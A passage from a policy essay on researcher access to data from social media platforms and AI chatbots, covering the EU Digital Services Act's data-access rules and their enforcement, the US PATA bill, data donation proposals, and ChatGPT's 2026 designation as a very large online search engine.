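| Legal ways to scrape public data, and easier data donation (2023) | Nothing, because the delegated act covers only paragraph 4 |
| Access to data from smaller services (2024) | Nothing, because this would require a change to the DSA itself |

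The Commission met CSMaP's most important request, to keep companies from choosing who studies them. Several other groups also commented, so CSMaP's advice may not have been decisive. The Commission went further on timing than CSMaP wanted. The draft had set a limit of 21 working days for a full decision, and CSMaP feared that such a short review would lead to more rejections of complex applications. The Commission gave regulators almost four times as long for every application.

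The inventories matter because researchers cannot request data they do not know exist. CSMaP gave the example of Meta's "break-glass" measures of 2020. The final rules list logs of changes to content moderation systems among the data researchers can request. A team that routinely requested these logs would have a fair chance of noticing a similar intervention, even if the company's catalogue omitted it.

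In 2024 and 2025 the UK regulator Ofcom also gathered evidence on researcher access. In its *Comments on Ofcom’s Call for Evidence on Researcher Access* (2025), CSMaP repeated much of what it had told the Commission. It asked for mandatory access to public data, common security standards, tools that make it easy for users to donate their records, and audits of the data that companies provide.

A newer idea was that regulators might require platforms to run regular experiments with outside researchers, much as financial regulators require banks to undergo stress tests. Neither PATA nor Article 40 would require this, though experiments are the best way to find out whether a platform causes changes in its users. But a stress test examines a bank's accounts, whereas an experiment changes what people see, so a mandate would need rules on consent and on which changes are acceptable.

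The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since given the UK government the power to require data sharing and left officials to work out the details, according to Project DISCO's *Researcher access under the Online Safety Act*, which is critical of the EU's process. Ofcom's *Researchers’ access to information from regulated online services* offers the government several policy options that it could combine.

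### Enforcement so far

The Commission and national regulators have met with the platforms to support the first requests from vetted researchers, according to Digital Watch's *EU advances DSA researcher access with platform roundtable*. It is unclear how many requests researchers have filed and how many the regulators have granted or refused, so for now the case for paragraph 4 depends mainly on what it says, not on evidence of how it has worked.

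Paragraph 12 has a longer record, which is discouraging. In the first year of access to public data, researchers ran into inconsistent application forms, stalled requests and poor data, according to the Weizenbaum Institute's paper. CSMaP told Ofcom that the Meta Content Library, which replaced Meta's popular research tool CrowdTangle, had drawn criticism over data quality and application times. It also reported that the cheapest package for X's API cost $42,000 a month for 50 million posts, far beyond most research grants.

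In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision that a company had broken the DSA. Part of the fine was for an inadequate archive of advertisements and a paid blue checkmark that misled users. The rest was for restricting data access, through barriers in X's application process and terms of service that prohibited eligible researchers from scraping public data. The Commission's objection to those terms is also useful to researchers studying other platforms, because it treats some scraping as part of the right to public data.

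In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to fix its advertising archive and researcher access and gave the company six months, until January 2027, to carry it out. MLex's *X’s action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026) adds that the board of national regulators had found the plan inadequate overall. The US government has announced that it will join Elon Musk's attempt to overturn the fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

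The cases against Meta and TikTok have moved more slowly. The Commission opened its TikTok investigation in February 2024. Twenty months later, it preliminarily found that neither company gave researchers adequate access to public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Meta told DW that it disagreed and had already changed its data access tools. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine each company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

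Both companies have since settled other parts of their cases. TikTok made binding commitments on advertising, but the investigation into data access continued, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*. On November 30, 2026, the Commission accepted Meta's commitments on how users report illegal content and appeal moderation decisions. Ströbele Romero (2026) notes in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* that the Commission is still not satisfied with Meta on several points, including the lack of an effective tool for outsiders to monitor elections in real time. As of early December 2026, the findings on researcher access against both companies still appear to be preliminary.

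A legal right to data has clearly not been enough to make companies cooperate, but it has allowed regulators to penalize them for refusing. When Twitter ended free API access in 2023, American researchers could only protest, whereas under the DSA a regulator could fine the company and demand a plan. Enforcement is slow, though, and a fine in late 2025 came too late for a researcher who needed data for the 2024 European elections.

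### Six principles for other countries

In February 2026, Lancieri, Peukert and Tucker (2026) called for broader laws in *6 principles for independent research in a digital world*. Filippo Lancieri teaches law at Georgetown and Christian Peukert is a professor at the University of Lausanne. The principles came out of a conference workshop in Ascona, Switzerland, and about 40 researchers signed them, though not the rest of the article. All three authors developed the framework. Lancieri and Peukert wrote the manuscript, and Tucker gave feedback and edited it, so the article is a weaker guide to his own reasoning than the 2020 chapter. The principles are:

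1. Researchers should be able to use public information.
2. Society needs independent research to monitor and evaluate what firms do.
3. Firms must make it easier for outside researchers to get relevant data.
4. Firms must not be able to block or vet findings.
5. Universities, journals and similar institutions must protect good-faith researchers from legal risks.
6. Academics must safeguard the ethics and integrity of their own research.

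A footnote makes an exception to the fourth principle for "reasonable requests for review," such as a check that a paper does not violate users' legal right to privacy. Some check like this makes sense, and the 2020 chapter also called for one, but the footnote lets the company conduct it. Lancieri and colleagues complain in the same article that companies have abused privacy claims to avoid scrutiny, and a company could use a privacy review the same way.

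The footnote might well allow TikTok's demand to see papers thirty days before publication if TikTok described it as a privacy check. The footnote sets no time limit and mentions privacy only as an example of a reasonable request. PATA handles this better by giving the review to a government agency.

The first of the article's three legal reforms would guarantee independent researchers access to platforms' internal data. Lancieri and colleagues call the DSA a promising starting point but object that it covers only the very largest platforms and only research on risks in the EU. They describe the European law and PATA as "workable models." That description is generous, since Congress has never passed PATA and vetted access in Europe was less than four months old when the article appeared.

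Their criticism of the DSA's reach is stronger. CSMaP had pointed out in 2024 that political activity was moving to services below the EU's threshold, such as Telegram. Extending the law to all of them would create a different problem, because data mandates could strain the resources of small platforms, as CSMaP told Ofcom. CSMaP suggested periodic reviews to find emerging services where risks are growing, which seems more sensible than a single lower threshold.

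The restriction to EU risks also conflicts with a model that Lancieri and colleagues admire. Researchers who want confidential US Census records may need background checks, training and approval from the Census Bureau, but officials mostly judge their methods and have limited say over their topics. Under Article 40, a regulator must decide whether the topic concerns a systemic risk in the EU. The definition of systemic risk is broad enough to cover most research on European politics, but a study of an American election would not qualify on its own, even if the platform kept all the data in Ireland.

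The second reform would protect researchers who collect public data themselves, for example by scraping. This protection would be most valuable where formal access does not exist or a company is stalling. Existing copyright exceptions help in some cases, but they may not resolve conflicts with contracts, privacy law or cybersecurity rules.

The third would protect academics from strategic lawsuits against public participation (SLAPPs), which companies or individuals bring to discourage criticism through the cost and stress of defending against them. Anti-SLAPP laws let courts dismiss weak claims early. Most US states have such laws, but there is no federal one, and coverage of academics is uneven. The EU adopted an anti-SLAPP directive in 2024, so the article is wrong that the EU has no direct equivalent. Member states had until May 2026 to write the directive into national law. It applies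 only to civil cases with a cross-border element and leaves purely domestic lawsuits to each country.

Universities and journals could act without new legislation. Lancieri and colleagues want universities, foundations and professional associations to consider creating legal defense funds, and groups of journals to keep lawyers on retainer. They also want journals to accept studies based on scraped public data despite the legal uncertainty, and to weigh the social benefit of a finding against the interests of those who would prefer to hide it. Peer reviewers have no special training in weighing these interests. They would also have to consider the people whose posts are collected, who may object even if the company has no good reason to.

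The most practical proposal is for journals to publish the agreements under which researchers obtained a company's data, leaving out only the price of purchased data. Many journals already ask whether a firm could review a paper before publication, but not what else the firm required. If the agreements were public, researchers could refuse a bad condition by pointing out that readers would see it. Authors would also have to disclose any relationship that could influence their work. Lancieri, Peukert and Tucker all disclose research support that came at least partly from Google.

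## Extending the demand to AI companies (2023 to 2026)

Tucker began applying his argument to AI companies about a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In November 2023, he and Zeve Sanderson, a colleague at CSMaP, published *Beyond Red Teaming* in Tech Policy Press. Red teaming means trying to make an AI system do something it shouldn't, so that the company can fix the problem. President Biden had just included it in an executive order, and it was one of the main methods under discussion for finding out what harm chatbots might do.

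Sanderson and Tucker called red teaming vital but pointed out that it shows what a determined person can get a chatbot to do, not what most people do with it. ChatGPT already had an estimated 100 million users, and outsiders knew little about who they were or what they asked. Usage matters for judging risk, as Marsh (2026) explains in *We Need Google Trends for AI*. A chatbot that gives a harmful answer to a question 1 percent of the time could do a lot of damage if millions of people ask that question, but almost none if nobody does. Testers can estimate the error rate by asking the question many times, but to know how many people ask it, they need usage data (records of what people ask an AI system and what it answers).

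### The proposal for donated chats

Congress had made little progress on a mandate, so Sanderson and Tucker proposed a quicker option, in which companies with consumer chatbots would make it easy for users to donate their records to research through a download or an API. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, also called for donation tools and research APIs the next year in *Grounding AI Policy* (2024).

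The alternative was to record chats with a browser plug-in, which Sanderson and Tucker treat as scraping even when participants install it willingly. They prefer donation because plug-ins are expensive to build and capture almost nothing on phones, every extra step for participants makes the sample less representative, and companies can threaten legal action, as Facebook did against the NYU team.

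The points about phones and legal risk are strong, but the one about samples is only partly right. An easier process keeps people who would otherwise have given up. It doesn't win over those who refuse because they asked a chatbot about an illness or an affair, and researchers may need those conversations most. A donated file also contains only what the company puts in it, whereas a plug-in records what appeared on the screen. TikTok's files seem to have gaps, so researchers would want some plug-in data to check the donations against.

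*Beyond Competition* (Sanderson, 2024) describes the practical difficulties of asking participants to download their own files. They often need a computer and a fast connection, and one research team invited people to a facility to help them through the process. Sanderson proposes that companies send the records directly to a research archive when a user agrees. OpenAI already let users download their chat history, but it did so voluntarily, and some other chatbots had no export feature.

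Persily and Tucker had argued in 2020 that samples of consenting users cannot settle some important questions. Sanderson and Tucker did not retract that claim, and they acknowledged that donors may differ from other users in ways researchers cannot measure or correct for. They treated donation as a near-term measure and said pressure for a mandate should continue. Donation also has a lasting advantage over company logs, because researchers can survey donors and connect what they ask a chatbot with their political attitudes or offline behavior.

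Their claim that donation raises no privacy concerns is the weakest part of the article. They reason that a social media feed contains other people's posts, while a chat contains only the user's prompts and the chatbot's answers, both of which belonged to the user under OpenAI's terms. But those terms only settle ownership between the user and OpenAI. Someone who pastes in a message from a spouse has put another person's information into the file without that person's consent. Sanderson was more careful in 2024, calling the privacy risks "more limited" than those of social media and citing reports that people were using chatbots to write performance reviews.

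Sanderson and Tucker also argued that data donation would help the companies. Anyone can keep prompting a chatbot until something goes wrong, so without research on ordinary use, news coverage would be mostly about failures. Independent studies would probably show a more mixed picture. AI companies seem to agree that research on ordinary use helps them, since they now publish many statistics on it. But they produce most of these statistics themselves and can choose to release only the favorable results.

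### Tucker's 2026 essay

In February 2026, Tucker returned to the subject in an essay for NYU's Democracy Project, *Embracing Platform Transparency in a Digital World to Strengthen Democracy*. He warned against what he calls "inference by anecdote." There is so much searchable content online that a person can find an example of almost anything, but examples don't show how common something is, whether it is growing or what causes it. Lawmakers need to know these things when they decide on age verification or phones in schools.

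Tucker reviewed the three routes to data from the 2020 chapter and concluded that the two without a mandate leave researchers dependent on the companies. In 2023 he and Sanderson had listed data donation as a way to work independently of the companies, but in 2026 he counted donations that rely on a company's own download tool as cooperation. The newer classification is more accurate, because a company can change or withdraw the tool. It also means the 2023 proposal could not be a lasting solution by Tucker's own standard.

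In a short passage on chatbots, Tucker points out that researchers who lose access to a social network's API can still scrape public posts, but most chats are never public. Only the AI companies know how people use chatbots and what the chatbots tell them. He therefore wants the public, rather than the companies, to decide whether companies share data, and to make sharing "a component of doing business in democratic polities."

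This is a principle, not yet a proposed law, and Tucker acknowledges that many details remain. He does not say which AI companies a law should cover, whether researchers should see conversations or only totals, who would approve the research, or how to protect users. He and his co-authors did not answer these questions in their article on six principles, published that month. Lancieri and colleagues, in discussing legal reform, treat AI developers as companies that scrape other people's data. They suggest that lawmakers who change the rules for those companies should consider researchers too.

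PATA excludes private messages between people, so Tucker also needs a reason to give researchers access to private conversations with a chatbot. One possible reason is that a single company's chatbot writes one side of its conversations with a very large number of users, so a flaw in it can affect them all. Private messages between friends have no such common source. This would better justify studying the chatbot's answers than studying everything users type, although researchers usually can't interpret an answer without the question.

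### What outsiders can see now

OpenAI now publishes more data on ordinary use than outsiders had in 2023. The October 2026 update of its *Signals individual data* draws on a sample of messages from July 2024 to September 2026. It covers the free and paid accounts that individuals usually manage, and shows where people use ChatGPT and how much of that use is for work. Anyone can download the figures. OpenAI adds statistical noise to them, a technique called differential privacy, so that nobody can reliably work out what a particular person wrote.

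OpenAI also worked with researchers from Harvard and Duke on a study of about 1.5 million conversations from May 2024 to July 2025. Automated tools sorted the messages so the researchers did not have to read them. The study estimated that about 10 percent of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, publishes an Economic Index that sorts samples of conversations by the kind of work they involve. Google has published research based on an internal dataset called ATLAS but has no comparable dashboard. Marsh points out that these projects concentrate on work and the economy, and that the companies choose the categories. Outsiders cannot learn from a chart of work and personal use how often people ask about a particular candidate or what answers they get. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made a similar criticism of companies'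 safety reports, including Anthropic's, writing that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit."

WildChat is a public collection of more than three million donated chatbot conversations, which researchers can read in full. The Allen Institute for AI gathered them by offering a free chatbot to people who agreed to share what they typed. People who know strangers may read their chats probably leave out some of what they would ask in private, so WildChat is better for studying how conversations unfold than for estimating how common a topic is. Surveys have more representative samples but depend on what people remember and are willing to report. Marsh cites a 2026 Pew survey in which about half of American adults had used chatbots and one in four used them daily.

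Outsiders can also test chatbots themselves, but an official API may give different answers from the ordinary product, and companies often block other ways to automate the questions. The companies' terms of service add uncertainty. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) reports that these terms change over time and differ greatly in how specifically they restrict researchers and ordinary users.

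Marsh ran into the limits of voluntary access while studying chatbots and the 2024 German state elections with AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group. The team wanted to test the chatbots with questions voters actually asked, so it requested counts of election-related terms from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. The team modeled its request on Article 40(4) of the DSA, which was not yet fully in operation, so the companies could refuse.

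Microsoft supplied counts for specific keywords, mostly by month. They showed 2,000 to 4,000 election-related prompts per state in August and more than 6,000 in September, the month of the elections. Data from a later request showed that prompts before the 2025 federal election mentioned the far-right Alternative für Deutschland much more often than other parties. But Marsh couldn't see what people had asked about the party, and the team had no chance to refine its request after seeing the first results. A prompt that mentions a party might come from a supporter, an opponent or a student doing homework, so the counts are weak evidence of the party's appeal.

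Marsh proposes an AI chatbot version of Google Trends, the public tool that shows how often people search for a term. The chatbot version would help researchers choose realistic test questions and would expose far less than access to the conversations would. It would not show how people respond to the chatbots' answers, and outsiders would still have to trust the company's counts.

### ChatGPT as a search engine under European law

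When Sanderson and Tucker wrote in 2023, no generative AI company was large enough to fall under the DSA's data access rules. In February 2024, Sanderson thought many chatbots were very unlikely to reach the threshold soon, but ChatGPT reached it quickly. OpenAI has to report how many people in the EU use ChatGPT's web search feature. Quinn's *ChatGPT Search Inches Toward Strict EU Oversight as Users Surge* describes a rise from about 11 million monthly users to more than 41 million in half a year. The figure was 120.4 million by October 2025 and, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026), 159.1 million by the time the Commission designated ChatGPT under the DSA.

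On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

The DSA defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets users search, in principle, all websites and returns results in any format. Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi (2026) argued in *Searching for Answers* (Verfassungsblog) that an answer composed from web pages is a result in another format. That is a reasonable reading. Their argument that ChatGPT is an intermediary, a service that handles information from others, is weaker. They say it hosts information because it stores users' feedback, but a critic could reply that OpenAI's model generates the answers and that storing feedback doesn't change this.

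The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service," a generative AI system that functions as a search engine because it can search the web in response to a prompt. Burges Salmon, a law firm, notes that ChatGPT is the first AI assistant to be designated this way, and expects providers of other assistants with web search to study the decision closely. OpenAI could contest it, as Amazon and Zalando contested theirs, according to Pinsent Masons, another law firm.

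The decision's effect on chats that involve no search is less clear. Vermeulen and Lemoine observe that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, though the 159.1 million people include only those who use search. They suggest that ordinary chat might count as a "related system," whose risks OpenAI would have to assess along with those of the search engine. But they also mention that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging service. OpenAI could cite that precedent to argue that ordinary chats should be excluded.

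Suppose the American team from the earlier examples asks how often ChatGPT gave older users false claims about a European election. The record of an answer falls within the designated service if ChatGPT searched the web first. Otherwise, OpenAI could refuse to supply it by arguing that the law does not cover it. Both kinds of answer appear in the same window, and a user might not notice the difference. Data limited to searches could therefore miss much of what voters read. Even if the law covers only search, Vermeulen and Lemoine argue, regulators could examine how the model's training and design affect its search answers.

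Article 40's two rights also differ in how much they help researchers who study chatbots. Paragraph 12, which covers public data, helps people who study social media because so many posts are public, but on ChatGPT it would give access to little beyond material that users have chosen to publish. The valuable records are private, so researchers will depend on paragraph 4, which requires regulators' approval and takes longer. If a team applied in January 2027 and every stage took the full time allowed, the team would get its data around September, barring extensions or a lawsuit.

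Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch is already using paragraph 4 to study Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with search results. AlgorithmWatch asked Google how many people still visit websites after a search, to find out whether the summaries are drawing readers away from news sites. Researchers could make a similar request to OpenAI about how ChatGPT chooses its sources. That is clearly a question about search, so it avoids the dispute about ordinary chats.

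### Whether PATA would reach a chatbot

PATA would almost certainly not cover ChatGPT. The 2023 Senate text uses several tests to define a platform, and PolicyRisk's summary of the current bill, S. 3292, lists the same tests in simpler language.

| Test in the 2023 text | ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Users can register to create, share and view user-generated content | Arguably yes, since users can share conversations |
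| Users can generate content that other users can view | Arguably yes, for the same reason |
| The service exists primarily for users to interact with other users' content and for the company to show them ads | No, because people mainly interact with the model's answers |
| At least 50 million monthly US users for most of the past year | Very likely |

OpenAI's move into advertising would not change the result, because the third test requires both ads and interaction with other users' content. The sponsors also do not seem to have had chatbots in mind. Coons's office announced the bill in January 2026 as a measure about social media companies and did not mention chatbots.

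The bill might cover chatbots inside social networks. It defines a platform as the company that operates a qualifying service, so researchers might be able to request some data on Meta's chatbot within Facebook or on Grok's public replies on X. Oddly, they would then have access to data on social media companies' chatbots but not on the most widely used chatbot.

The safe harbor has the same limit because it covers only research on platforms as the bill defines them. A team that recorded ChatGPT conversations with users' consent would still face the legal risk that Sanderson and Tucker described in 2023.

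Congress could add chatbots to the definition, but it would also have to rewrite the privacy rules. PATA excludes "direct and private messages between users," and a chatbot is not a user. If Congress changed only the definition, the bill would protect a message to a friend but not a conversation with a chatbot about the same problem.

### Private conversations and unverifiable totals

Chats can be more revealing than social media posts, because people describe symptoms, debts and family conflicts in their own words and at length. Removing names does not make such text anonymous. In 2006, AOL released millions of search queries with numbers in place of users' names, and reporters at The New York Times identified one woman from her searches. A chat history contains much more information that could identify someone than a list of queries does.

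Totals are safer to share than conversations, and they would answer many of Tucker's questions, such as how many people ask a chatbot about an election and whether older people do so more often. But to produce totals, companies first sort the conversations with automated tools that make mistakes. An outsider can't measure those mistakes without comparing some of the tools' labels with the actual conversations.

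In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) examine another kind of AI disclosure. Laws including California's AB 2013 and the EU's AI Act make developers describe the data they train models on. The researchers find that these laws often require too little information to achieve their stated goals, that regulators have trouble checking whether the information is accurate, and that disclosure may not change what companies do or what the public understands.

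Their subject is training data, but the first two criticisms also apply to chat logs. Tucker wants the public and lawmakers to be informed but has not specified which usage data would achieve this. Outsiders also cannot verify figures like OpenAI's, just as they cannot verify the training data summaries that AB 2013 requires. This strengthens Tucker's case for giving researchers access instead of relying on published statistics, but it does not mean researchers need everyone's conversations. A law could require companies to publish totals and let a few approved researchers check the labels on a random sample of conversations inside a secure facility, where they could read the text but not take it away. Even that would expose some people's private conversations to strangers without their consent, so lawmakers would have to decide whether to limit the sample to users who had agreed, which would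 make the check less reliable.
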